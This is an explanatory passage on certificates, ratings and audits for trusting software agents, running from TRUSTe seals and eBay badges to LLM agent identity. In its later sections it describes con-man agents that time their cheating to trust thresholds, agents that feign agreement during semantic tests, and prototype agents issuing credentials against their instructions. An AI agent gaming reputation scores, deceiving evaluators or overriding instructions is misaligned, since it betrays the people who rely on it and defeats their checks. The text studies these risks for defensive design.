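P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

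TRUSTe had certified 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have lowered the odds that the site was trustworthy from about 39 to 1 to about 17 to 1.

Spence's condition, that a credential must not be worth the expense and effort for bad applicants, helps explain this. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own descriptions of their practices, so a bad site could get the seal about as easily as a good one. It also got its income from the sites it certified. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change anything. One member offered "free" gifts, and after testers gave it an email address, that address received 485 messages a week.

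BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely. They had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, so its certificate partly depended on past behaviour. But the process was slow and had produced only 631 certificates, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants. Its better result could also be due to chance. If sites with the seal were untrustworthy at the same rate as sites without it, about seven of the 287 would be expected to be untrustworthy, and there would be about a 7 per cent chance of finding three or fewer.

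TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which can fail an automatic test in more ways. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and TRUSTe's members still did worse. They also did worse after he controlled for a site's popularity and type.

A stronger objection to judging the seal by SiteAdvisor's tests is that TRUSTe had no rule against sending hundreds of emails or offering spyware, so a site could fail the tests without breaking the seal's requirements. The comparison therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to conduct visitors cared about, but not that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. Another objection is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

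TRUSTe argued in a blog reply that SiteAdvisor sometimes errs towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas an accreditation programme errs the other way. It added that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in the programme, and that it had listed a third by mistake. Removing three sites from the 50 would lower the share only to 5.1 per cent. The share does depend on which members one counts, and was 3.4 per cent among all 1,554 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 2006, including unpopular ones.

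That share had grown from zero in January 1998, when there were 28 members. Edelman judged former members by their recent behaviour, so the increase is evidence that worse sites joined, not that the original members became worse.

### Certificates that nobody rechecked

TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every member once a year. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that the company had agreed to settle charges that this claim deceived consumers. The FTC alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.

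The reviews were supposed to catch changes such as a new owner, a switch to earning money from advertising, or a privacy policy that now allowed more uses of personal data. A careful visitor could click on the seal to reach a page on TRUSTe's website showing the holder's name and the seal's validity date. That page would expose a site that had copied the image, but it didn't show whether a review had been skipped.

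TRUSTe had to pay $200,000, about what 25 clients would pay in a year at the highest rate Edelman lists, $7,999. The FTC's final order, approved in March 2015, forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, and each violation could cost the company up to $16,000.

The FTC did not allege that the companies TRUSTe failed to review had broken its rules, so we can't tell from the case how many seals had become false. The skipped reviews also can't explain much of Edelman's result, because his membership data end in January 2006, before TRUSTe skipped most of the reviews.

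### Does requiring a licence raise quality?

A licensing law can improve quality even if customers never look at a licence, by keeping bad professionals out of the market. Farronato and colleagues therefore examined the laws separately. They scored each state's rules for 18 occupations by the fees, exams, education, experience and minimum age required, then compared the outcomes of 923,735 requests on the platform.

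Pest controllers in Oregon face rules of about average strictness: they must be 18, pay $206 and pass two exams. Rules one standard deviation stricter resemble those for plumbers in Rhode Island, who must be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams, attend five hours of classes and have five years' experience. An increase of this size went with the following changes:

| | Average | Change with stricter rules |
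|---|---|---|
| Quotes per request | 1.9 | 2.2% fewer |
| Quoted price | $411 | 3.9% higher |
| Price paid | $239 | 3.2% higher |
| Hires that led to a five-star review | 48% | No significant change |
| Customers who later posted another request | 23% | No significant change |

For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, buyers paid about 21 per cent more. The estimates are precise enough that a rise in five-star reviews of more than about one percentage point is unlikely.

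States with strict rules might also have had larger or harder jobs. Farronato and colleagues controlled for this using customers' detailed descriptions of their jobs, such as the size of the house, and got nearly the same results. But they excluded occupations in states without state-level licensing rules, so they compared strict rules with lenient ones and did not test what would happen without licensing.

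The more serious limit is how the study measures quality. A customer can judge whether a roofer was punctual and polite, but may not discover for years that the roofer ignored basic safety measures. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their data may miss very rare but costly mistakes. Licensing might prevent such mistakes without affecting star ratings.

### eBay's badge, a certificate computed from past behaviour

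eBay gives a badge to sellers whose record meets its standards. The badge is a certificate, because eBay issues it and a seller either has it or doesn't. But eBay computes it from the seller's past behaviour, so it is also a reputation score with a threshold already applied. A buyer who sees only the badge can't tell whether a seller barely qualified or far exceeded the standard.

*When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), an American Marketing Association interview with researchers, reports that eBay's trust badge was for a time the only sign of reputation on the site's search results page. eBay later redesigned the badge to judge sellers less by reviews, which could reflect things outside their control, and more by actions the company could verify.

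eBay had earlier replaced its "Powerseller" badge with "eBay Top Rated Seller", which had stricter requirements and new measures of performance. In *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) used eBay's internal data to compare markets where many sellers lost the badge with markets where few did. More new sellers entered after the change, especially where more of the existing sellers had lost the badge. The newcomers' quality also varied more, with more very good and very bad sellers among them.

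An invented example suggests why. Suppose a market has equal numbers of good, middling and poor sellers, who satisfy 95, 85 and 60 per cent of their customers:

| Who gets the badge | Average with the badge | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
| Good and middling sellers | 90% | 60% |
| Good sellers only | 95% | 72.5% |

Under the stricter rule, a good newcomer looks better before and after earning the badge. A poor newcomer benefits too, since buyers now expect more from sellers without the badge. A middling newcomer loses, because it can no longer hope to earn the badge.

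Both averages in the example rise although no seller has improved. Researchers therefore have to follow individual sellers or look at the whole market to find out whether a stricter badge raises quality. In a 2018 draft, Hui and colleagues report that some existing sellers improved their service to keep the badge, and that overall quality rose slightly.

Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan found in *Reputation and Regulations* (2016) that the price premium from having a badge fell after eBay added a guarantee for buyers. This makes sense because a buyer who can get a refund loses less by choosing a seller without a badge. Suppose an item costs $100, and 2 per cent of orders from badged sellers fail, compared with 10 per cent from others. The badge is then worth $8 to a buyer who would lose the whole price, but only $2 if a guarantee covers three-quarters of the loss.

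Hui and colleagues found that sellers' quality rose after the guarantee and that low-quality sellers left the market at a higher rate. The badge therefore became less valuable to buyers while the market improved. *More Trusting, Less Trust?* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2013), a study of early online trade in China, however, presents a model in which buyer protection can reduce trust. The effect may depend largely on who pays for refunds. If the seller pays, the guarantee works like the bond described earlier, but if the platform pays, a dishonest seller may keep its gain.

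More honest ratings can also raise quality. In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers, because some sellers had used it to retaliate against criticism. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that the change improved the overall quality of the marketplace.

### Which results could carry over to software agents?

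A purchasing agent can check every credential named in its policy, every time, with almost no effort. The finding that home-repair customers neglect licences is therefore the least likely to carry over to agents that follow written rules. An agent that runs on a language model and has more discretion might give a certificate more or less weight than its owner wants.

The manufacturer could measure that weight more directly than economists can with people. It could give many copies of its purchasing agent the same offers, add a certificate to one offer for half of the copies, and compare their choices. Farronato and colleagues had to approximate such an experiment by using a delay in the platform's paperwork.

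Buyers who can see a credential can't always confirm it. When Farronato and colleagues looked up licences that professionals had mentioned in their profiles, they found many hard to verify on state licensing boards' websites. They suggest that a professional might have registered under another name, let the licence expire or held a different kind of licence. A signed credential tied to an agent's key solves the name problem, but the purchasing agent still has to check that the credential is current and covers the right kind of work.

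Edelman's result is more likely to carry over, because it depends on what a certificate costs each applicant and how much the applicant gains from it. If purchasing agents refuse every uncertified translator, a dishonest operator gains more from a certificate with lax requirements than from a website seal that many visitors never noticed.

However, agents might find out sooner that a certificate is worthless. Edelman suggests that worthless seals survive because some users learn slowly or not at all. If all users learned from experience, they would ignore these seals and no site would pay for them. Purchasing agents that pooled their records could keep repeating his comparison. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as TRUSTe's, they would need to know how about 300 certified agents and many uncertified ones had behaved. They could find this out for late deliveries, but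 not for leaks that nobody notices.

A strict requirement might exclude fewer competitors among software agents than among human workers. Every plumber in Rhode Island has to gain five years' experience separately, whereas an operator could have one translation program examined and then run a thousand copies. But if the examiner missed a flaw, every copy would have it, and if the operator later altered the copies, the certificate could become wrong for every customer at once.

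The eBay sellers who improved their service did so to keep the badge, and an agent's operator would have the same incentive. But an operator can change a program much faster than a seller can reorganise a business, so it could also meet the standard just long enough to earn the badge.

Of the customers' habits, their response to a first review would be the most dangerous for purchasing agents to copy, because reviews of agents can be easier to fake. Faking a review on the home-repair platform would have required at least an account and some effort, while a false rating on Base, one of the blockchains with a public registry of agents, costs about a quarter of a cent.

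## How soon does each method notice that an agent has changed?

An agent that relies on ratings learns that another agent has changed once enough customers have reported bad results. If it relies on credentials, it learns when the issuer finds out and acts, or when the credential expires. Either method can take anywhere from an hour to a year or more, depending largely on how the other agent changed.

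### Four ways to change, and the traces they leave

| Change | Example | Trace in the ratings | Trace elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | The operator stops updating its legal dictionary. | Complaints become slightly more common, and none stands out. | Lower scores in a new test |
| Sudden fault | A software update makes the agent misread decimal commas. | Similar failures for many customers, all after one date | The operator's error logs |
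| Takeover | A thief copies the agent's key, or a new owner buys the operator. | None while the work stays good | Perhaps a theft report or a new bank account |
| Deliberate turn | After years of honesty, the operator sells the prices in one valuable contract. | At most one bad rating, with good ones before and after | Usually none |

Nobody has much reason to hide a sudden fault, and an honest operator will probably repair it before the ratings have fallen far. But a thief or a dishonest operator can choose which customers to harm and serve the rest well, which keeps the score high and makes the few complaints look like accidents.

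### Forgetting old ratings

Suppose the translation agent has done 200 good jobs and no bad ones, so the beta formula gives it 201/202. If every later job goes badly, the estimate after *b* bad jobs is 201 ÷ (202 + *b*), which first drops below 0.8 after 50 bad jobs. After 2,000 good jobs, the same drop would take 500 bad ones. An agent with an excellent record can therefore do the most harm before its score falls noticeably.

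A forgetting factor *r* shortens this delay. The relying agent multiplies its counts of good and bad jobs by *r* each time a new outcome arrives, and then adds the new outcome. During a long run of good jobs, the good count approaches 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*), which is 10 for a factor of 0.9. The estimate then changes as follows:

| Latest outcome | Good count | Bad count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
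| Long run of good jobs | 10.00 | 0.00 | 0.917 |
| First bad job | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0.833 |
| Second bad job | 8.10 | 1.90 | 0.758 |
| First good job | 8.29 | 1.71 | 0.774 |
| Second good job | 8.46 | 1.54 | 0.788 |
| Third good job | 8.61 | 1.39 | 0.801 |

Two bad jobs are now enough to take the estimate below 0.8, but three good ones bring it back.

Forgetting also limits how much the relying agent can learn. With a factor of 0.9, no record counts for more than ten jobs, so the estimate cannot rise above 0.917. No agent could then qualify for the manufacturer's unprotected contract, which required a probability of about 0.99. A factor of 0.99 lets the estimate just reach that figure, but then it takes 22 bad jobs in a row to bring the estimate below 0.8.

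A short memory also harms honest agents. With a factor of 0.9, an agent with an otherwise clean recent record sees its score fall below 0.8 if it fails twice within eight jobs. An agent that randomly fails on one job in twenty has a 34 per cent chance of failing again within eight jobs of any failure. The manufacturer would therefore regularly refuse such an agent even though it had not changed.

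All these delays are measured in ratings, not hours. A translation program could accept hundreds of contracts before the first customer opened a finished translation. If customers detect only one leak in ten, the agent will on average have leaked 20 contracts by the second complaint, and by then the first may count for less.

### When forgetting helps

*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) derives a formula for the error of the beta formula with a forgetting factor, measured as the average squared difference between the estimate and the true probability that the next job succeeds. Its example is an agent with four states, in which its jobs succeed 100, 70, 30 and 0 per cent of the time. Between jobs, the agent stays in the same state with probability *s* and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random.

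If *s* is below one half, the agent has probably moved on by the next job, so its latest results are a poor guide. The relying agent then does best to forget nothing and use the long-run average. If *s* is above one half, some forgetting helps, but the best factor depends on how rarely the agent changes. For the four-state agent, the formula gives these values, with the errors as square roots so that they are on the same scale as the estimate:

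| Probability of staying in the same state | Average jobs between changes | Best forgetting factor | Error with that factor | Error without forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

A wrong guess increases the error. If the manufacturer uses 0.95 for an agent that changes every ten jobs, the error is 0.28 instead of 0.19. If the agent never changes, forgetting only discards useful evidence.

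ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting makes sense only when changes are rare, and that the right forgetting factor remains hard to choose. They mention an earlier suggestion to use 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of jobs over which the agent's behaviour stays the same. But nobody had said how to estimate *m*, and a relying agent that knew *m* would already know much of what it wants to find out about the other agent's behaviour.

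They also note that even a factor of 0.9 leaves little certainty, about as much as plain beta has after eight observations. Their formula gives ten observations, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

### Alternating good and bad conduct

An agent that understands the scoring can plan when to cheat. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, studied one that behaves well until its trust value reaches a threshold *T*, cheats once, and then starts rebuilding. It needs to know only the threshold to do this. Under the plain beta formula, however long the cheating has gone on, the agent needs *T* ÷ (1 − *T*) good jobs to make up for each bad one, which is 4 at a threshold of 0.8 and 19 at 0.95.

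With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.8, the agent in the table above could cheat twice and recover with three good jobs. It couldn't repeat that pattern, because the earlier bad jobs would still count a little. From then on it would need five good jobs for each bad one, but it could keep cheating at that rate indefinitely. This limit is slightly stricter than plain beta's because the formula's imaginary bad job never fades, while the real record never counts for more than ten jobs.

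FIRE, the model that also uses references from past customers, has a similar weakness. It scores trust from −1 to 1, and a time constant sets how quickly old ratings lose weight. To meet a trust threshold of 0.8, a cheater needs five good jobs for each bad one when the constant is 4, and eight when it is 32. A smaller constant makes the score fall further after a bad job, but also recover faster.

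In the simulations, the relying agent kept dealing with the cheater while the cheater's score recovered. A manufacturer that refuses any agent scoring below 0.8 would not, but the cheater could rebuild its score on brochures for less demanding customers if all ratings go into the same score.

One remedy is to make trust fall faster than it rises. A model that Yu and Singh published in 2000 does this with two settings, α for good outcomes and β, a negative number, for bad ones. For an agent with a high trust value, the rule is easiest to follow through the shortfall, the distance from full trust:

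- A bad job divides the shortfall by 1 + β.
- A good job multiplies the shortfall by 1 − α.

With α = 0.1 and β = −0.2, a bad job raises a shortfall from 0.2 to 0.25, and three good jobs then lower it to 0.18. In general, recovery takes ln(1 + β) ÷ ln(1 − α) good jobs, rounded up. The harshest settings that Salehi-Abari and White tried, 0.025 and −0.35, require 18. But the number of good jobs needed is still fixed, so an agent that gains enough from each betrayal can keep betraying and recovering.

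Salehi-Abari and White had earlier proposed a scheme in which trust becomes harder to regain after each betrayal. Each bad outcome makes later good outcomes count for less and later bad ones for more. If a good outcome initially counts for 0.1 and a bad one for −0.2, then at the adjustment rate they used in 2010, an agent needs 4 good outcomes to recover from its first betrayal, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 for the next four. They proved that an agent cannot exploit this scheme forever by repeating a fixed cycle of good and bad conduct.

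However, the scheme treats accidents the same way, and its settings never return to their original values. An honest agent that fails on 2 per cent of its jobs completes about 49 successfully between failures. From the fifth failure on, those successes are too few to repair the damage, so the agent would eventually lose its good reputation. A cheater in the same position could return under a new name and start again at 4.

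Another remedy is to weight each rating by what was at stake, which Jøsang and Ismail's system allows. Suppose a brochure counts as 1 and a confidential contract as 100. After 200 good brochures, a single leaked contract lowers the plain beta estimate to 201/302, or 0.67, and at a threshold of 0.8 the cheater needs 400 more good brochures to make up for each leak. But the weight has to reflect the possible loss. A contract that costs $30 to translate may contain prices worth $1,000 to a competitor, and the rating system would normally record only the $30. Weighting also makes a false complaint about a contract count 100 times as much as one about a brochure.

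### Modelling the change itself

A hidden Markov model assumes that an agent changes. In the model, the agent is in one of several states, each with its own success rate, and has some probability of moving from one state to another. The relying agent can't see the state, but it can use the outcomes so far to calculate how likely each one is.

ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen, in *HMM-based Trust Model*, give an example of an agent with two states. Jobs succeed 95 per cent of the time in the good state and 5 per cent of the time in the bad state. Between jobs, the agent moves from good to bad with probability 0.1 and back with probability 0.12. After a long run of successful jobs, the predicted probability that the next one succeeds is 0.86. One failure lowers it to 0.38, whereas the beta formula with a factor of 0.9 would still give 0.83. The drop is so large because failures are rare in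 the good state and normal in the bad one, so one failure raises the probability of the bad state from about 10 to 69 per cent.

The prediction recovers just as quickly, returning to 0.80 after one good job and reaching 0.85 after a second. An agent that cheats on one job at a time would therefore recover sooner than under any of the schemes above, unless the relying agent noticed the pattern and refitted the model.

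In practice, the relying agent doesn't know the states or the probabilities and has to estimate them from the record. ElSalamouny and colleagues simulated this with the same four-state agent as in the earlier analysis, but fitted a hidden Markov model with only two states to sequences of 300 outcomes. When the agent changed often, the model predicted better than the beta formula with any forgetting factor. When the agent was more stable, a well-chosen factor did slightly better than the model, and most other factors did worse. Since nobody knows in advance which factor will work well, the hidden Markov model may still be the safer choice. But it needs a long record, which a newcomer doesn't have, and the tests used only simulated agents.

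The model also assumes that changes happen with fixed probabilities. This suits a service that is sometimes overloaded, but not an operator that waits for a valuable contract before it cheats, because that operator's conduct depends on what the contract is worth. *Modeling Context Aware Dynamic Trust Using Hidden Markov Model* includes the context of each interaction as well as its outcome, arguing that context reveals a lot about an agent's intent. Such a model could learn that an agent does good work on cheap jobs and cheats on expensive ones, but only after the agent had cheated on a few.

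### How long a false certificate stays in use

With credentials, the delay has separate parts. If the deletion certificate becomes false today, relying agents will go on accepting it for

the shorter of (time left until expiry) and (time to detect the change + time to decide on revocation + time to spread the news)

Suppose relying agents download the auditor's list of revoked certificates once a day. The auditor takes 30 days to discover that the translation agent's operator now keeps documents, and five more to decide. With a stolen key, the operator notices after two hours and the auditor decides within one. The longest exposures are then:

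| | Operator keeps documents | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| One-year certificate, revoked | 36 days | 27 hours |
| One-hour certificate, renewed automatically until the auditor stops it | 35 days and 1 hour | 4 hours |
| One-year certificate, never revoked | 1 year | 1 year |
| One-hour certificate, renewed automatically and never stopped | No limit | No limit |

A short certificate lifetime mainly speeds up the last step, spreading the news. For the stolen key, where detection and the decision take only three hours, it cuts the exposure from 27 hours to 4. For the change in conduct, it saves less than one day out of 36, because the auditor keeps renewing a false certificate until it discovers the change. If the auditor never checks again, automatic renewal is worse than a single one-year certificate, because the one-year certificate expires.

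How soon a change in conduct is noticed depends on how often somebody checks that conduct again. In the earlier example, the operator moved to cheaper storage a month after its audit, so even hourly certificates based on that audit would have been false for the same eleven months. TRUSTe's seals had the same weakness because it skipped reviews.

Repeated inspections cost money, though. At $100 each, hourly inspections would cost $876,000 a year. The auditor could instead have a program test every hour whether deleted files are gone, but it could check only the servers that the operator connected to it.

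Revocation also comes too late for any contract that the manufacturer's server has already released.

### Scores that decay between audits

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes that an AI agent's certified scores should shrink until somebody audits it again. An audit measures from 0 to 1 how well the agent keeps to its instructions, resists invented claims, and adjusts its position when someone challenges it with ethical conflicts. The weakest result determines the agent's tier, which limits the total penalties on the contracts it may hold at one time. After a time *t*, each score counts as

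certified score × e^(−λt)

Suppose λ is 0.1 per month, the agent's weakest score is 0.9, and its tier requires 0.6. The score falls below 0.6 after about four months, and the agent then needs a new audit to keep the tier.

Under the formula, this decay slows over time, with the score losing about 0.09 in the first month and only 0.03 in the twelfth. Baxi, however, says that the decay is slow at first, so that recent certificates keep their value, and then accelerates.

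The mistake matters less than it might because permissions come in steps. An agent keeps all the rights of its tier until its score crosses the limit, so the curve effectively sets an expiry date, which is later the further the score starts above the limit. An agent certified at 0.65 would keep its tier for less than a month. But the score falls at the same rate whether or not the agent has changed, so only the next audit can reveal a change.

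The proposal therefore adds random audits. At each time step, the probability of one is

1 − e^(−μ × time since the last audit)

where μ is larger for higher tiers. With daily steps and μ = 0.01, the probability is 1 per cent on the first day after an audit and about 10 per cent on the tenth. Half of all agents would face another audit within 12 days, and 95 per cent within 24. An agent that fails loses its tier immediately.

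Agents can partly predict these audits, because the risk of one is lowest just after the last, although Baxi says that agents can't predict them and so can't prepare. An agent that began to cheat the day after an audit would have an 86 per cent chance of getting through five days without another. A constant probability of 8 per cent a day would require about as many audits overall and would reduce that chance to 66 per cent.

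Even a well-timed audit of this kind would miss an operator that copied the prices from the server. The paper proves its results under idealised assumptions and says they still need testing in simulations or a pilot.

### Rechecking a shared vocabulary

What an agent means by a word can also change. If the translation agent's operator retrains it, the agent might come to use "confidential" only for documents marked as secret, while the manufacturer still uses it for every contract with prices. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing and certifying individual words between two agents, and repeating the test on a schedule.

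For each word, both agents judge the same sample of cases and say whether the word applies, doesn't apply, or neither. A public ledger records their answers. The word is certified if the two agents give definite answers on enough of the cases and an upper confidence limit on how often they contradict each other is low enough, for example 5 per cent. Meeting that limit at 95 per cent confidence takes 52 comparisons without a contradiction, or 87 with one. The agents then use only certified words for important decisions. At each scheduled recheck, they judge new cases, and any word that fails loses its certificate.

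Schoenegger and colleagues simulated two agents using six colour words over 50 rounds, and changed one agent's meaning for a word at round 10. Without rechecking, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. Rechecking removed the changed word from the certified set and brought disagreement back to about 2 per cent, but the average number of certified words fell from 4.4 to 3.5. That number rose to 4.0 when one agent adopted the other's meaning and they repeated the test.

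Disagreement rises to 4.6 per cent, which is still below the limit of 5 per cent, but this figure is an average over all certified words. If the agents use every word equally often and only one has changed, they must disagree on that word about 13 per cent of the time. A relying agent that watched only the overall rate would miss this, so testing each word separately is worth the extra work.

Even with monthly rechecks, a word that changes at a random time stays certified for about two weeks afterwards on average, and for up to a month. Schoenegger and colleagues say that agents that change quickly may need more frequent checks, but they give no rule for choosing the interval. In their test on two versions of a small language model, restricting the agents to certified words cut disagreement from 5.3 to 2.6 per cent. That test covered only the first certification, so the evidence for rechecking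 comes entirely from simulated agents.

The method assumes that agents answer honestly during the test. An agent could pretend to agree and later act on a different meaning. The paper says this is probably beyond current systems because it would take several steps of planning, but it doesn't test that claim, and its introduction lists agents that behave differently under evaluation as a possible cause of trouble.

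### Before the first betrayal

Every formula in this section, including the plain beta formula, gives two agents with identical records the same score, even if one agent's operator decided this morning to sell the prices in the next contract. An auditor who inspected both operators yesterday would have found the same servers and the same deleted files.

Once somebody detects a betrayal, a shorter memory, a better model or an hourly certificate can reduce the number that follow. None of them gives advance warning of a first betrayal if there are no earlier signs, so the manufacturer could lose whatever it has entrusted to the agent by then.

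## What exactly is certified or rated when the agent runs on a language model?

A test or rating measures a language model together with its instructions, tools, memory, and operator. A credential often identifies only one of these, or only the agent's key, so the rest can change while the credential stays valid and the old ratings stay on record.

### Six parts of the translation agent

Suppose the translation agent's operator rents a language model from another company. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. With each job, the operator gives the model written instructions, such as "never quote one customer's contract to another". The model can use tools, including a legal dictionary and a web search, and it keeps a memory of preferred terms from earlier jobs. The operator chooses all of this. A signing key identifies the agent to strangers.

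| Part | What a credential or rating attached to it survives | What can go wrong while it still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | New instructions, tools, operator or key | New instructions tell the same model to skip its final check. |
| Instructions | A new model, operator or key | A new model follows the same instructions less closely. |
| Tools | A new model or new instructions | The new model pastes confidential clauses into the web search. |
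| Memory | A new model, if the operator copies the memory across | A price from one customer's contract turns up in another's translation. |
| Operator | Any technical change | The operator switches to a cheaper, less accurate model. |
| Signing key | Any other change, even a change of operator | A buyer or a thief uses the key with a different agent. |

A credential "survives" a change if it still refers to the same thing afterwards, though it may no longer be good evidence of how the agent behaves. A credential attached to the key survives every change in the table except a change to the key itself, so on its own it gives the manufacturer very little evidence of the agent's conduct.

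At the other extreme, an issuer can attach its credential to a hash, a short code computed from the agent's files that identifies that exact version of the software. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so the credential lapses even if the operator only corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions. The problem is worse for agents that learn on the job. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governable Individuals* that a hash of such an agent's weights is out of date after the first update. The translation agent's operator can't hash the weights at all, because the company that owns the model doesn't share them.

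### When a new version inherits an old record

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that language-model agents lack the grounding that reputation mechanisms need. A change of model is one way this can happen. Suppose the operator switched models after job 300. The old model did 298 good jobs and 2 bad ones, and the new model has done 33 good and 7 bad. Their combined record is the one from the earlier examples, 331 good jobs and 9 bad, which gives an estimate of 0.97. The new model's record alone gives 34/42, or 0.81.

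Customers could treat the operator's earlier versions like earlier holders of a certificate. Starting every new version at 0.5 would waste evidence about the operator, the instructions and the tools, which may not have changed. If the earlier versions had success rates averaging 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula for certified newcomers gives a starting record of about 17 good jobs and 1 bad one. After its 40 ratings, the new version would have an estimate of 0.86.

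A new version can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, although it had become better at complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

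An operator may deliberately exploit an old record by keeping the agent's name and replacing the model behind it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies a related case, in which agents abandon a good reputation and build a new identity. Suppose a cheaper model saves $3 a job, and the agent's future business is worth $190, as before. Switching pays if the chance that customers notice and leave is below about 1.6 per cent per job. A model that makes only slightly more mistakes could easily stay under that.

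### Four proposals for what to bind together

Four recent proposals attach trust to different combinations of parts. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) gives each agent a long-lived identifier and credentials from third parties. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) would certify a whole installation for a limited time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) would adjust an agent's permissions whenever the evidence behind them changes. Qin and colleagues define an agent's identity by a fixed set of limits.

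| Proposal | What it binds together | What triggers a recheck | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* | An identifier, the agent's current keys, and issuers' statements about its role or rights | The start of each conversation, but not a change of model | A prototype with four agents |
| Hsu and colleagues | Model version, surrounding software, tools, access rights, hosting and a named owner | The end of a fixed period, or a change on a stated list | No pilots yet |
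| Shajari | The agent's permissions and the evidence that justifies them | A change that affects the evidence or the policy, even if the agent stays the same | Software tests with a simulated broker |
| Qin and colleagues | The agent's purpose, its limits, and who may change them | A request to widen the limits | Tests of components, but no full demonstration |

Under the 2025 proposal, two agents that meet must each prove control of their identifier and show credentials from an issuer the other accepts. An agent can replace its keys without going back to the issuers. In the prototype, language models ran this procedure by following written instructions. They sometimes misspelled or dropped part of a credential, which made the signature check fail. In one of more than 800 runs, an agent failed to authenticate itself, but both agents agreed to issue a credential anyway, against their instructions.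 The model running the check can therefore fail too, and the researchers plan to give much of its role to ordinary code. They leave open how to decide which issuers deserve trust, but mention adapting the European Union's lists of trusted issuers, which now cover people and companies, as one option.

#### A profile that expires

Hsu and colleagues certify a deployment, meaning one installation of an agent with its own access rights, because the same product carries different risks with different rights. Their Agent Reliability Profile describes how independently the agent acts, what work it does, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls apply to it. The evidence can be the institution's own documents, its own tests, or tests by an independent assessor. The Profile's overall level is that of its weakest element, so an assessor's tests of the controls can't make up for an untested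 claim about how independently the agent acts.

In both worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, the Profile lasts one month or until the model, tools or controls change materially. A Profile for the translation agent would therefore lapse when the operator switched models, provided the operator knew of the switch and reported it. Hsu and colleagues circulated the proposal as a draft in September 2026. They list as an open question which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one.

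The people who supervise the agent also affect whether the Profile is accurate. If the Profile is based on the assumption that a person reviews every important action, but the logs show that reviewers approve actions within seconds and never reject any, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more independent than its settings suggest. They propose testing reviewers by occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless proposal and blocking it before it takes effect.

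#### Permissions that follow the evidence

Shajari distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to the present situation. Suppose an assessor tested the translation agent on German sales contracts last week, and the manufacturer now sends a Japanese patent licence. The assessor's report is valid because it is genuine and recent, but it doesn't apply to this job. Shajari's scheme could then reduce the agent's authority from delivering translations to preparing drafts for a person to check. New evidence could restore that authority, up to a maximum set in advance.

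The scheme also covers approvals that have been granted but not yet acted on. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41 of its permissions. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit and a new version of the permissions, version 42. The program that controls access to the market rejects the order because it carries the old version number, and the order then needs fresh approval. Shajari tested this kind of rejection, among other rules, with a simulated broker, and presents the results as evidence about one implementation in one field. The scheme can react only to changes that someone detects, so if a model provider doesn't disclose an update, the agent's permissions could stay the same.

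#### An identity that leaves out the model

In the companion paper *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), the operator writes down the agent's purpose, forbidden effects and maximum authority. A hash of this document becomes the agent's identity. The weights, memory, skills and tool versions stay outside the document, so they can change every day without affecting the hash. A separate program, the gate, examines the effect of each action before allowing it. The agent can tighten its limits on its own, but widening them requires the operator's signature and produces a new hash.

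Looking at effects matters because two actions that are harmless separately can do damage together. The translation agent needs to read the contract, and it may search the web for legal terms. If it puts a clause from the contract into a search, it discloses confidential text. A gate that approves actions by name would allow both steps, while one that tracks where the text goes can refuse the search.

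Qin and colleagues prove that over *n* checks

P(the agent ever exceeds its limits) ≤ P(the gate misjudges an effect) + P(someone bypasses the gate) + P(someone replaces the limits without changing the hash)

Nothing the agent learns appears on the right side. The agent may come to propose much worse actions, but each one still has to pass the gate. The proof assumes that the agent can't alter the gate or the limits, and that the probability of misjudging an effect has a known bound over the whole run, even if the agent looks for weaknesses.

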